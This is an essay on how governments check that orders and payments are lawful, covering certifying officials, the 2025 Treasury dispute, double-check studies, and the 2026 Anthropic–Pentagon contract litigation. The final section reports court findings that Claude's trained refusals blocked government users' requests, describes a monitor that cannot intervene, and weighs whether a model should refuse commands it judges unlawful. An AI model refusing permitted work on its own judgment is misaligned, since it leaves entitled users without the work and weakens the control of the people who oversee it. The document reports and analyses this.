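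Congress set up this division in 1941. Under section 3325 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, the disbursing official, who pays out the money, checks that a voucher is in proper form, that an authorized person has certified it, and that its arithmetic is correct "on the facts certified". The official takes those facts as given, much as a launch crew doesn't question the president's reasons for a launch order.

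The certifying official's signature covers far more. Section 3528 of the U.S. Code, *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, makes this person responsible for the facts on the voucher, the arithmetic and "the legality of a proposed payment". The official must repay any payment that the law prohibited, that the government did not legally owe, or that resulted from a misleading certificate. The Department of Defense has required its certifying officers to be organizationally separate from the people who disburse the money.

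Under section 3529, a certifier who is unsure can ask the Comptroller General for a ruling before signing. The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Under GAO's *Responsibilities and liabilities of certifying officers* (1975), an officer's good faith on a legal question depended on whether he was in doubt and, if so, whether he had asked for a ruling. An officer who followed an instruction from a superior or an agency lawyer on a doubtful payment could not expect relief from liability. A certifier in doubt was therefore safest asking someone outside the agency, whereas a soldier who doubts an order usually runs less legal risk by obeying it.

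GAO held that a certifier became liable as soon as an improper payment went out, and that a heavy workload was no excuse. But if an agency had good safeguards, a certifier could approve a payroll without examining every time sheet.

In 1991 the Justice Department rejected the Comptroller General's part in this system. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Comptroller General's Authority to Relieve Disbursing and Certifying Officials From Liability* (1991) relied on a Supreme Court ruling that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. The office reasoned that deciding whether an agency's payment was legal is an exercise of that power, as is deciding whether to sue the official who approved it. It told Justice Department officials to take their doubts to their own general counsel, and promised not to sue anyone who had obtained an opinion that the payment was legal. The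 Treasury gives certifying officers throughout the government similar advice in a training sheet, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Relief from Liability*.

In *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore* (2007), GAO held that it could still decide whether to relieve a Defense Department certifying officer of liability for four improper purchases totalling $402.81. It denied him relief because he had not acted in good faith.

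The 1991 change left certifiers less independent, because their protection now comes from a lawyer who usually works for the agency head who wants the payment. GAO isn't neutral when Congress and the president are fighting over money, but at least it doesn't work for the agency.

Personal liability has limits too. An official can repay $402.81, but nobody on a government salary could repay $50 million. For large payments, the threat of liability presumably works by making officials careful and giving them a reason to refuse, not by recovering the money.

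Splitting the checks also lets each side blame the other when something goes wrong. An agency that disburses its own international payments sent six batches through the Treasury's system twice, at a cost of nearly $300,000, and took 38 days to recover the money. The bureau's managers blamed the agency for certifying the payments without verifying them. The inspector general agreed that the agency should have noticed, but said the bureau's system should have rejected the duplicate batch numbers.

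The same audit found a weakness in how the bureau determines whose certificates to accept. Agency heads appoint payment officials on forms that the bureau must check for completeness. Of the 66 forms the auditors tested, 31 were incomplete, but the bureau's staff had validated them anyway. Some lacked the signature by which the appointee accepts the responsibilities of the job. The auditors found no evidence of fraud, but a certificate of legality gives less assurance if the person who signed it never formally accepted responsibility for it.

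### The Treasury dispute of 2025

President Trump began his second term by ordering a pause in foreign development aid. Four days later, political appointees at the Treasury asked David Lebryk, a career civil servant and then acting secretary, to stop payments from the aid agency USAID. Lebryk replied that he doubted the Treasury had the legal power to block a payment once an agency had certified it, and suggested that the State Department, which oversaw USAID, rescind the payments itself. *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system*, by Polantz and Mattingly for CNN, describes this email exchange based on a source familiar with it.

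Lebryk also warned of "personal liability issues". Tom Krause, a software executive, led the Treasury's team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. Krause told Lebryk to consider "an equal alternative liability", meaning the risk of not complying. Lebryk left the following week after more than 35 years at the Treasury.

Here, limiting disbursing officials to checking form protected payments that agencies had certified as legal, though people usually worry that such a limit will let illegal payments through. If disbursing officials could question the legality of certified payments, anyone who controlled the payment system could hold up any agency's spending by raising a legal doubt about it.

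The Treasury then adopted a process that came closer to Lebryk's suggestion. Robinson (2025), the official in charge of federal disbursements, described it under penalty of perjury in *Affidavit of Vona Robinson*. Payment files wait in a "landing zone" before agencies certify them. The plan was to flag USAID's files there for the State Department, but the State Department decided to intercept them before they reached the Treasury. From 31 January, the bureau instead looked for files from four other accounts and sent copies to the State Department for a same-day review.

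On 7 February the review held up four files of refugee assistance until the afternoon, when the State Department concluded that it had no authority over them. Three days later the bureau received a payment request from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, another aid agency, whose own certifying official asked the bureau not to process it. Robinson knew of no properly certified payment that the bureau had failed to make because of the DOGE team's work. She was supporting the government's side in a lawsuit, but her account is specific and gives dates.

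So the rule held, but the pressure now came before anyone had signed. The rule bars the Treasury from second-guessing a certificate, but it does not help a certifier whose superiors tell him not to issue one.

The dispute also exposed a threat to authenticity. The bureau meant to let Marko Elez, the DOGE team's technical specialist, read the Secure Payment System's database but not change it. By mistake, it gave him write access. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reports that his account could have modified payment amounts, and a certifier's signature offers no protection if someone else can change the amount afterwards. GAO found no evidence of any changes. The court's opinion in *State of New York v. Trump* suggested that the bureau discovered the error only after Elez's single session on 5 February, but GAO and the Treasury Office of Inspector General later found that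 the bureau had corrected it on 1 February.

Nineteen states had brought that case. On 21 February Judge Jeannette Vargas barred the DOGE team from systems holding payees' personal and financial data, but refused to bar it from developing ways to halt payments. She was remedying the threatened disclosure of the states' bank details, so her order did not settle whether Lebryk was right about the law. In May she allowed more of the team's members access if they met training and vetting conditions. The injunction was still in force in late November 2025 while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*.

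### Ministerial directions in Britain

The most senior civil servant in a British government department is also its accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for the department's spending. According to the UK government, accounting officers personally approve significant projects in advance. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can question them in public.

A British accounting officer must check each proposal for regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. The UK government (2023) defines regularity as having a legal basis, authority from Parliament and the Treasury, and room in the agreed budget. Propriety concerns standards of public conduct. The officer's approval therefore combines legal and practical judgements, unlike an American certificate.

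An accounting officer who thinks a proposal fails any of the four must ask the minister for a written direction to proceed. If the minister gives one, the accounting officer carries it out and cannot block the spending. The minister then bears the responsibility, much as a German official's superior does after confirming a disputed instruction. The accounting officer sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, who normally passes them to the committee, and departments usually publish them.

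A direction works well for disputes about value, because an elected minister is entitled to decide that a project is worth its price, but it cannot give the minister a legal power that Parliament has withheld. In 1991 Sir Tim Lankester, the accounting officer for overseas aid, objected that the Pergau dam in Malaysia was a bad use of £234 million. Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary, directed him to pay. The direction protected Lankester, but in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful. The statute allowed spending only on sound development, and the poor economics Lankester had objected to meant the dam did not qualify.

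Accounting officers can also miss a legal problem. In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office, asked for a direction on the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda because he could not show that it was value for money. He considered the plan regular and proper, but in November 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously held it unlawful because Rwanda might return refugees to countries where they would be in danger.

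### "Form and legality"

Draft executive orders go through a legal review before the US president signs them. Under Executive Order 11030, which President Kennedy issued in 1962, a draft goes to the White House budget office and then to the attorney general, who considers its "form and legality". "Form" means things like drafting and style, not authenticity. If either office disapproves, the draft can go to the president only with a statement of the reasons for the disapproval. The attorney general leaves most of this work to the Office of Legal Counsel.

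These lawyers see a draft early enough to fix it, and they may stop some unlawful orders that the public never hears about. But they work for the attorney general, who would also certify a nuclear first strike under Betts and Waxman's plan, and whom the president can dismiss. The president can also sign an order despite the lawyers' objections, or rewrite Kennedy's order.

In January 2017 the office approved President Trump's first order restricting travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. Sally Yates, the acting attorney general, then told the Justice Department not to defend it. She explained that the office had checked only whether the order was lawful on its face and properly drafted, without considering what members of the administration had said about its purpose. Trump dismissed her the same day. Courts soon blocked the order, and the government replaced it twice before the Supreme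 Court upheld the third version, 5 to 4. The ruling didn't settle whether the first version was lawful. But Yates had identified a real limit of the office's review, because a lawyer who reads only the text can miss an unlawful purpose. Similarly, a signer who reads only an agency director's list of account numbers can miss that the director is targeting protesters.

The office's 1991 opinion on certifying officials raises the same concern about independence. Executive-branch lawyers decided that the branch's officials should consult its own lawyers instead of Congress's auditor. A Supreme Court precedent supported them, but they were ruling on the reach of their own branch's power.

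### Admiral Boyce's assurance

In March 2003, as Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, Britain's Chief of the Defence Staff, was preparing to send troops into Iraq, he asked the government for a plain statement that the invasion was lawful. He didn't try to judge that for himself, or assume it was lawful because the prime minister wanted it.

Until then the advice had been unclear. On 7 March the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had written to Tony Blair, the prime minister, that the safest course was to obtain another United Nations resolution, although a reasonable case could be made for acting without one. The Foreign Office's senior lawyers thought the invasion would be unlawful without that resolution, and one of them, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned over it. An admiral was poorly placed to settle that argument. Within a week of writing to Blair, Goldsmith concluded that the invasion would be lawful,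 and his office gave the military the clear answer it needed.

Boyce later said he wanted the government's law officer on record so that, if anyone ever prosecuted him or his troops, others would be implicated too. Britain had joined the International Criminal Court, which at the time could try people for crimes such as those committed while fighting a war, but not for starting an unlawful one.

Goldsmith's assurance to Boyce had two weaknesses. It was a yes-or-no answer, so it left out how uncertain the question was. It also depended on whether Iraq had committed further serious breaches of its obligations to disarm, and on that point Goldsmith relied on Blair, who wanted the war. Goldsmith's office asked Downing Street to confirm that Blair believed Iraq had committed such breaches, and the next day Blair's private secretary, Matthew Rycroft (later the accounting officer in the Rwanda case),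 replied that he did.

The official inquiry into the Iraq War, which reported in 2016, could not establish exactly what Blair had based his view on. It did not rule on whether the invasion was legal, but it found the way the government had decided the question "far from satisfactory".

### What makes an answer worth having

| | Who vouches for legality? | What can that person do when in doubt? | What does a wrong answer risk? | Who learns if someone overrules the objection? |
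|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal payments | Certifying official | Ask for a legal ruling first | Repaying the money | No set procedure |
| British spending | Accounting officer | Ask the minister for a direction | Public questioning by Parliament | Auditors, Parliament and usually the public |
| US executive orders | Attorney general | Disapprove, with reasons | No set penalty | The president |
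| Invasion of Iraq | Attorney general, at Boyce's request | Ask the prime minister to confirm the facts | No set penalty | No set procedure |

In every case, it is possible to identify the person who said the act was lawful. This makes it harder for officials to shift responsibility to one another, as the agency and the Treasury bureau tried to do over the duplicate payments. The person's assurance means more if they have something to lose by being wrong, and the certifying official, who may have to repay the money, has the most direct stake. But officials should fear the consequences of approving an unlawful act more than those of refusing to exceed their authority. Krause tried to make Lebryk fear the consequences of refusing, and a certifier who fears dismissal more than repayment may sign whatever they are given.

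Certifiers often have legal doubts, and refusing outright is risky. If they can ask a lawyer first, they don't have to choose between guessing and defying a superior. How reliable the answer is depends on the adviser's independence and knowledge of the facts. The Comptroller General was outside the agency, whereas an agency's general counsel is not. Goldsmith had the legal expertise that Boyce lacked, but relied on the prime minister for the decisive fact.

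A written record that an official was overruled is the rarest of these features, and only the British direction reliably sends that record outside the executive. Signing a direction does a minister little harm when the objection is weak, but a strong objection gives the minister a reason to reconsider before the money is spent, because Parliament, and perhaps a court, will read the signed document.

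## How reliable are people at these checks?

A certificate of legality is worth little if equally qualified people would give opposite answers. Researchers have tested whether people agree about proportionality, the limit on civilian harm that lawyers apply when they review nuclear strike options. Hospitals have produced much more evidence about simpler checks, such as whether a nurse has the drug the doctor ordered.

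### Experts who disagree

*Unreliable protection* (2020), by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, reports the main experiment on proportionality. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts on the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 US citizens. Participants said how much harm to civilians would be acceptable in an attack on a legitimate military target. The researchers looked at whether people agreed with one another, responded to relevant facts, and resisted bias.

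*Unreliable Protection* reports that the experts and officers, unlike the laypeople, responded well to relevant facts. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon on targeted killings, found something similar among 331 lawyers and legal academics. But in the 2020 experiment neither the experts nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing on how many civilian deaths were too many. Israeli officers tolerated fewer deaths than American officers did. Training seems to have taught these people which facts matter but not how much weight to give each one. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the researchers had hoped that experts could supply the number of deaths that would be too many, "but they couldn't".

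Three of the researchers discussed the result again in a 2022 philosophical article, *In Bello Proportionality*, and concluded that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. They did not repeat the study, so the finding still rests on two scenarios, and easier ones might have produced more agreement.

Suppose a command is lawful only if it is proportionate, and 60% of qualified lawyers would approve it while 40% would refuse. Whichever side is right, a lawyer picked at random has at most a 60% chance of being correct. An agency head who can choose the lawyer can choose one who will give the answer they want. Giving a signer hours instead of minutes would help them gather facts, but the people in the experiment disagreed even though they had the same scenarios.

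Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute recommends concentrating on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. A signer with a few minutes probably can't settle whether an attack is proportionate, but could confirm that someone has estimated the civilian deaths, that the estimate uses current intelligence, and that a lawyer has seen it.

Proportionality is also an unusually hard legal question. If the agency director's command to freeze protesters' accounts needs a warrant and a signer finds that none exists, few lawyers would dispute that the command is unlawful. Statman himself says that some war crimes are easy to identify, because everyone knows that killing civilians intentionally is murder. But recognising a crime doesn't guarantee refusal, as US troops' survey answers about bombing a city suggested.

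### Comparing and calculating

A hospital experiment allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of check. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (2018), Douglass, Elder, Watson and their colleagues had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treat a simulated patient, with either one nurse or two checking the drugs. The researchers planted a vial of the wrong drug and a wrong dose.

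*Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, reports that a single check caught the wrong vial 54% of the time but the wrong dose only 9% of the time. With a double check, those rates were 100% and 33%. The samples were small (the 9% was two pairs out of 22), but the gap between the detection rates for the two errors is large.

A nurse had to compare a label with an order to catch the wrong vial, much as a launch officer compares codes. Catching the wrong dose meant finding the patient's weight, doing a calculation, and doubting a number that looked official. Judging lawfulness is more like checking the dose, and often harder, because a dose has a correct answer that everyone accepts.

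People also get simple comparisons wrong when the work is routine. The Treasury bureau's staff only had to notice what was missing from appointment forms, yet they validated many incomplete ones.

### What a second checker adds

ISMP cites studies in which an independent double check caught 95% of errors, enough to cut a pharmacy's error rate from 5% to 0.25%. "Independent" means that neither person knows what the other found. The check is not independent if a nurse holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?", because the second nurse then knows what the first one found.

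A children's hospital in Sydney required independent checks for most drugs. In 2016 observers watched 298 nurses there give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and a second nurse almost always took part. But the check was independent for only 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, one nurse told the other something about what to expect.

These required checks made no measurable difference. Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 without one. These counts are high because they include departures from hospital procedure. The comparison is imprecise because only 231 doses lacked a complete double check, and the observers saw too few independent checks to learn whether those work.

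For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check. They asked about a quarter of the time, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Perhaps nurses asked when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. More careful nurses may also have asked more often, and an observational study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

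A randomised trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, directly tested independent checking with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, across 640 opportunities to catch planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' mistakes had been unrelated, the pairs should have caught about 89%, so they achieved roughly half the expected gain.

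Double checks helped only experienced nurses, who caught 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with double checks. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% with single checks and 67% with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. These newer nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means people make less effort when they share a task.

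Social loafing also affects people who supervise machines. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey asked 36 people to run a simulated chemical plant and check the decisions of an automated system they believed was reliable but imperfect. Out of 144 decisions, people who thought they were the only checker fully verified 112 on average. Those who thought a crewmate was also checking verified 85. Together, the two members of each pair covered 125 on average, not significantly more than one person working alone. With so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a real improvement. The automation never failed, so the researchers measured how often people checked, not how many failures they caught.

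### Sagan's guards

Scott Sagan warned about this problem in 2004 in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led officials to deploy more guards at US nuclear facilities. Engineers add backup components because independent parts rarely fail together. If two independent parts each fail one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. But guards know about one another, so they are not independent, and each may leave the work to the rest. A bigger force is also more likely to include someone secretly helping the attackers.

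*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's model of shirking. In the model, one guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If *n* guards are each effective with probability *e*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Bunn showed that the result depends heavily on how effectiveness declines as guards are added. He replaced the fixed drop with a proportional one, which he found more plausible because many facilities use large guard forces. The table works out the first six steps of each version.

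| Guards | Each extra guard takes 15 points off everyone | Each extra guard cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard cuts it by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn pointed out that there was no public data on which version was right. He added that a larger force can make a two-person rule possible, and that guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. He also noted that Sagan was giving a warning, not advising against more guards.

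The 2026 nursing trial gives a rough estimate of the effect of adding a second checker. If loafing explains the whole shortfall, each nurse's detection rate fell from about 66% to 53% when a partner joined, a drop close to Sagan's 15 points. But some errors were probably hard for both nurses to see, which would explain part of the shortfall. The trial also provides no evidence about groups of four or five, where the models differ most.

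### Two officials and a bribe

A second official may also join in the wrongdoing. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich. One player could offer a bribe, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted it could then keep the money and do nothing, or do the briber a favour that hurt the public by more than the two of them gained. In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two decided together and either could block the deal. If the two still disagreed after a second vote, they could exchange messages for a minute.

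With one official, 25% of the possible deals succeeded. If two officials had decided independently and each had gone along a quarter of the time, only about 6% would have succeeded. Instead, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they shared it. Schikora concluded from the officials' messages that arguments about profit had crowded out concern for the public.

Three features of the experiment make its result a little less bleak. A deal also failed when an official took the money and did nothing, so pairs may have kept corrupt bargains more often without being more willing to take bribes. Players couldn't report their colleagues, but the risk of being reported is one reason a real official might fear a second signer. Players also kept the same partners for ten rounds, which gave them time to build trust.

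Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts three laboratory experiments on the rule. Two found that the rule increased corruption, and one found that it reduced corruption. On this evidence, a government shouldn't assume that a second signature prevents corruption. It could make collusion harder by rotating signers and having them record their decisions before they talk, though these experiments tested neither measure.

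### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, cited six unnamed intelligence sources in reporting that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to select suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. According to Fortune (2024), the sources said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Intelligence staff reportedly knew the system was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. One source, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), said he would normally spend about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

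The army disputes this account. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, the army says it directs strikes only at military targets and describes Lavender as a database, not an AI system that identifies militants. Fortune could not verify what the sources said. The Guardian's similar report relied on the same six people, so it is not independent confirmation.

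If the sources are right, the officers had replaced a legal question with an easier one. A person can accurately tell in 20 seconds whether a target is male. But the check would miss any civilian man the system had mistaken for a militant. Suppose 10 of every 100 people on the list were there by mistake, and two of those 10 were women. Removing the two women would leave eight mistakes among 98 people, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

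The sources blamed the length of the list and the low importance of most people on it. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, the review would take more than 18 years. An army that wants a real legal judgement on every name therefore needs far more reviewers or a much shorter list, and a rule that a human must approve each strike provides neither.

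### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

Even an authenticity check can fail if the signers don't see what they are signing. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. The wallet released funds only after several authorised people had signed, and the signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between the company's own wallets.

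The thieves had tampered with the web page where the signers viewed transactions, which an outside supplier called Safe provided. The page showed the transfer the signers expected, but their signing devices received different data, which gave the thieves control of the wallet. That data was in a form that people could not easily read. The signatures were mathematically valid because the right people's keys had signed that exact data. But the order was not authentic, because the thieves had altered it before it reached the signers.

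ISMP distinguishes errors that begin in one person's head, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors that come from the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second person will usually catch the first kind, but even independent checkers often miss the second, because the same label misleads them both. Bybit was an extreme case of the second kind, and extra signers using the same page would probably have approved the transaction too. A signer who decoded the transaction with separate software could have noticed that it differed from what the page showed.

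Signers of AI commands could be misled in the same way if they read a summary while the system acts on a longer instruction. The summary might read "freeze the accounts in the fraud case" when the command lists other accounts as well. Signers need to see the command itself, preferably through software that the summary's author does not control.

### Making the harder check easier

People are fairly good at comparing an order with a fixed reference if they see the real order and make the comparison themselves. They do worse when they have to work out an answer or weigh competing values. But asking a more specific question can turn part of the lawfulness check into a comparison.

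In a 2010 simulation that ISMP describes, nurses used a checklist to look for errors, including drugs meant for a different patient. They caught 15% of the wrong-patient errors when the checklist did not specifically tell them to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it did. A signer who is asked "Is this command lawful?" is in much the same position as the nurses with the vaguer checklist. "Which court issued the warrant, and does it name every account in this command?" is a better question, because the signer has to find the warrant and compare it with the command.

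Working conditions also affect how reliably people check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that nurses were less likely to check properly when they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, lacked a second nurse or believed the check was unnecessary. The review also notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Training with visual reminders, regular feedback and barcode audits seemed to help, but the evidence was limited. ISMP recommends saving double checks for the riskiest tasks, because staff who must check everything lack the time to do it well.

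A government that followed this advice would send fewer commands to its legal certifiers and choose experienced ones. It would give them the facts and enough time, and have each one write down an answer before seeing anyone else's. These measures should make it easier to catch a missing warrant or an account the warrant does not cover. They would do less to settle whether an attack is proportionate. Certifiers who use a checklist can also miss an abuse its authors did not foresee, such as a valid fraud warrant that the director obtained to punish a critic.

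## Who decides what is lawful when a government uses AI?

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the department use a supplier's AI for anything the law permits, but doesn't name anyone to judge whether a particular use is lawful, so by default the department judges its own commands. The AI company Anthropic refused the clause, and the lawsuits that followed touched on who should make that judgement but didn't settle it.

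### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three layers of protection on the commercial version. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, safeguards detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and users agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a weaker second layer. Its monitor records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

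The usage policy for the department was looser too. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see the department's prompts. If the agency director worked at the Pentagon and told Claude Gov to trace protest organisers without a warrant, she might well break the policy, but Anthropic would not find out.

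In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits on surveillance and weapons. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave it three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

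Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk the following week.

### The supplier's case and the department's

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". On weapons, it argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company knew how its models fail and was not second-guessing how the department conducts operations. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

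Anthropic wanted to rule out two kinds of use even when the law allowed them, and neither reason was that those uses would be illegal. The department objected to a ban on lawful uses. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, complained of terms that would constrain it "beyond what is in the law".

Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which would have made the company something like a signer. He later said he was referring to a meeting in December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders had told the department that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, an officer in a hurry might have had to call a private company, whose "yes"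 would have meant that it was willing to make an exception, not that the order was authentic or lawful.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, defended the department's position on democratic grounds, arguing that the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war. He said a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

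Thayer's argument is strong against a supplier that approves or rejects individual operations, because Anthropic's executives are unelected, don't know the facts behind a command, and have commercial interests. The argument is weaker against a supplier that announces in advance what it won't sell. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and the department could buy a different model.

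The department is better placed than any supplier to judge whether a particular command is lawful, because it has the facts and the lawyers, but it would be judging its own command. Limiting the department to "any lawful use" adds little protection if the department alone decides what those words mean, since it was never entitled to use the model unlawfully. When government lawyers disagreed about the strikes on alleged drug boats, the executive branch settled the matter internally, and it could do the same with a disputed use of AI.

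The model could also judge whether a command is lawful. Unlike its maker, it receives the command, and it can refuse. The department regards that possibility as a risk, as did the appeals court.

### Two courts, two answers

The department excluded Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each exclusion in a different court. Lin heard the challenges to the designation under section 3252 of title 10 and to the orders Trump and Hegseth had announced online. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

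The courts disagreed from the start. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other exclusion while the case continued. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

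On 27 August Lin gave her final judgment on most of the claims. She held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a fair process and had gone beyond the statute. By then the government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could reach the military's systems through a back door. Lin found that once a model is deployed, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract and told him "we are very close here".

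Four weeks later the appeals court upheld the other exclusion by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation that was under way. He concluded that the department had good reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed. Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

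The difference comes partly from the statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 act covers "any person" and includes manipulating a product's design to deny or manipulate its use. A company that openly trains its model to decline certain tasks fits the description in the 2018 act more easily than the one in Section 3252.

The judges also read some of the same events differently. Lin discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but found that the agency had been using the commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The department's evidence about the overseas operation was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another contractor. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or what Claude could do. No one disputes that Amodei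 told the department, before it acted against his company, that Anthropic had no objection.

Katsas's concern applies even without a back door, because a company that can't change a deployed model has still influenced, through training, what the model will refuse. But Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and that the government's records contained no explanation of why those tests would miss such a problem.

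Neither decision settles who judges lawfulness. Lin accepted that the department may choose its suppliers, and Katsas held that it may exclude a supplier that rejects a contract term the department considers essential. Under either view, the department can require a company to accept "any lawful use" as a condition of a contract. The judges disagree about how much further the department may go to punish a company that refuses.

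On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

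### The terms OpenAI accepted

Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. As OpenAI first described it, the agreement lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept technical safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a staff memo as "safety theater".

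The important difference is who sets the limit on weapons. Anthropic set its own, which would have stayed in place if the law or the department's policy changed. OpenAI's limit refers to rules that the government writes. If the department relaxes its policy on human control, and no law or regulation requires the same control, OpenAI's limit relaxes too, without anyone renegotiating the contract.

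### Human judgement in weapons policy

The department's main policy on human control is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, last updated in January 2023. The directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, and it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has never been clearly defined. An officer could satisfy it by considering whether a target is lawful, or perhaps by just approving a list of targets.

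On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. So the department is now revising the policy that OpenAI's contract relies on.

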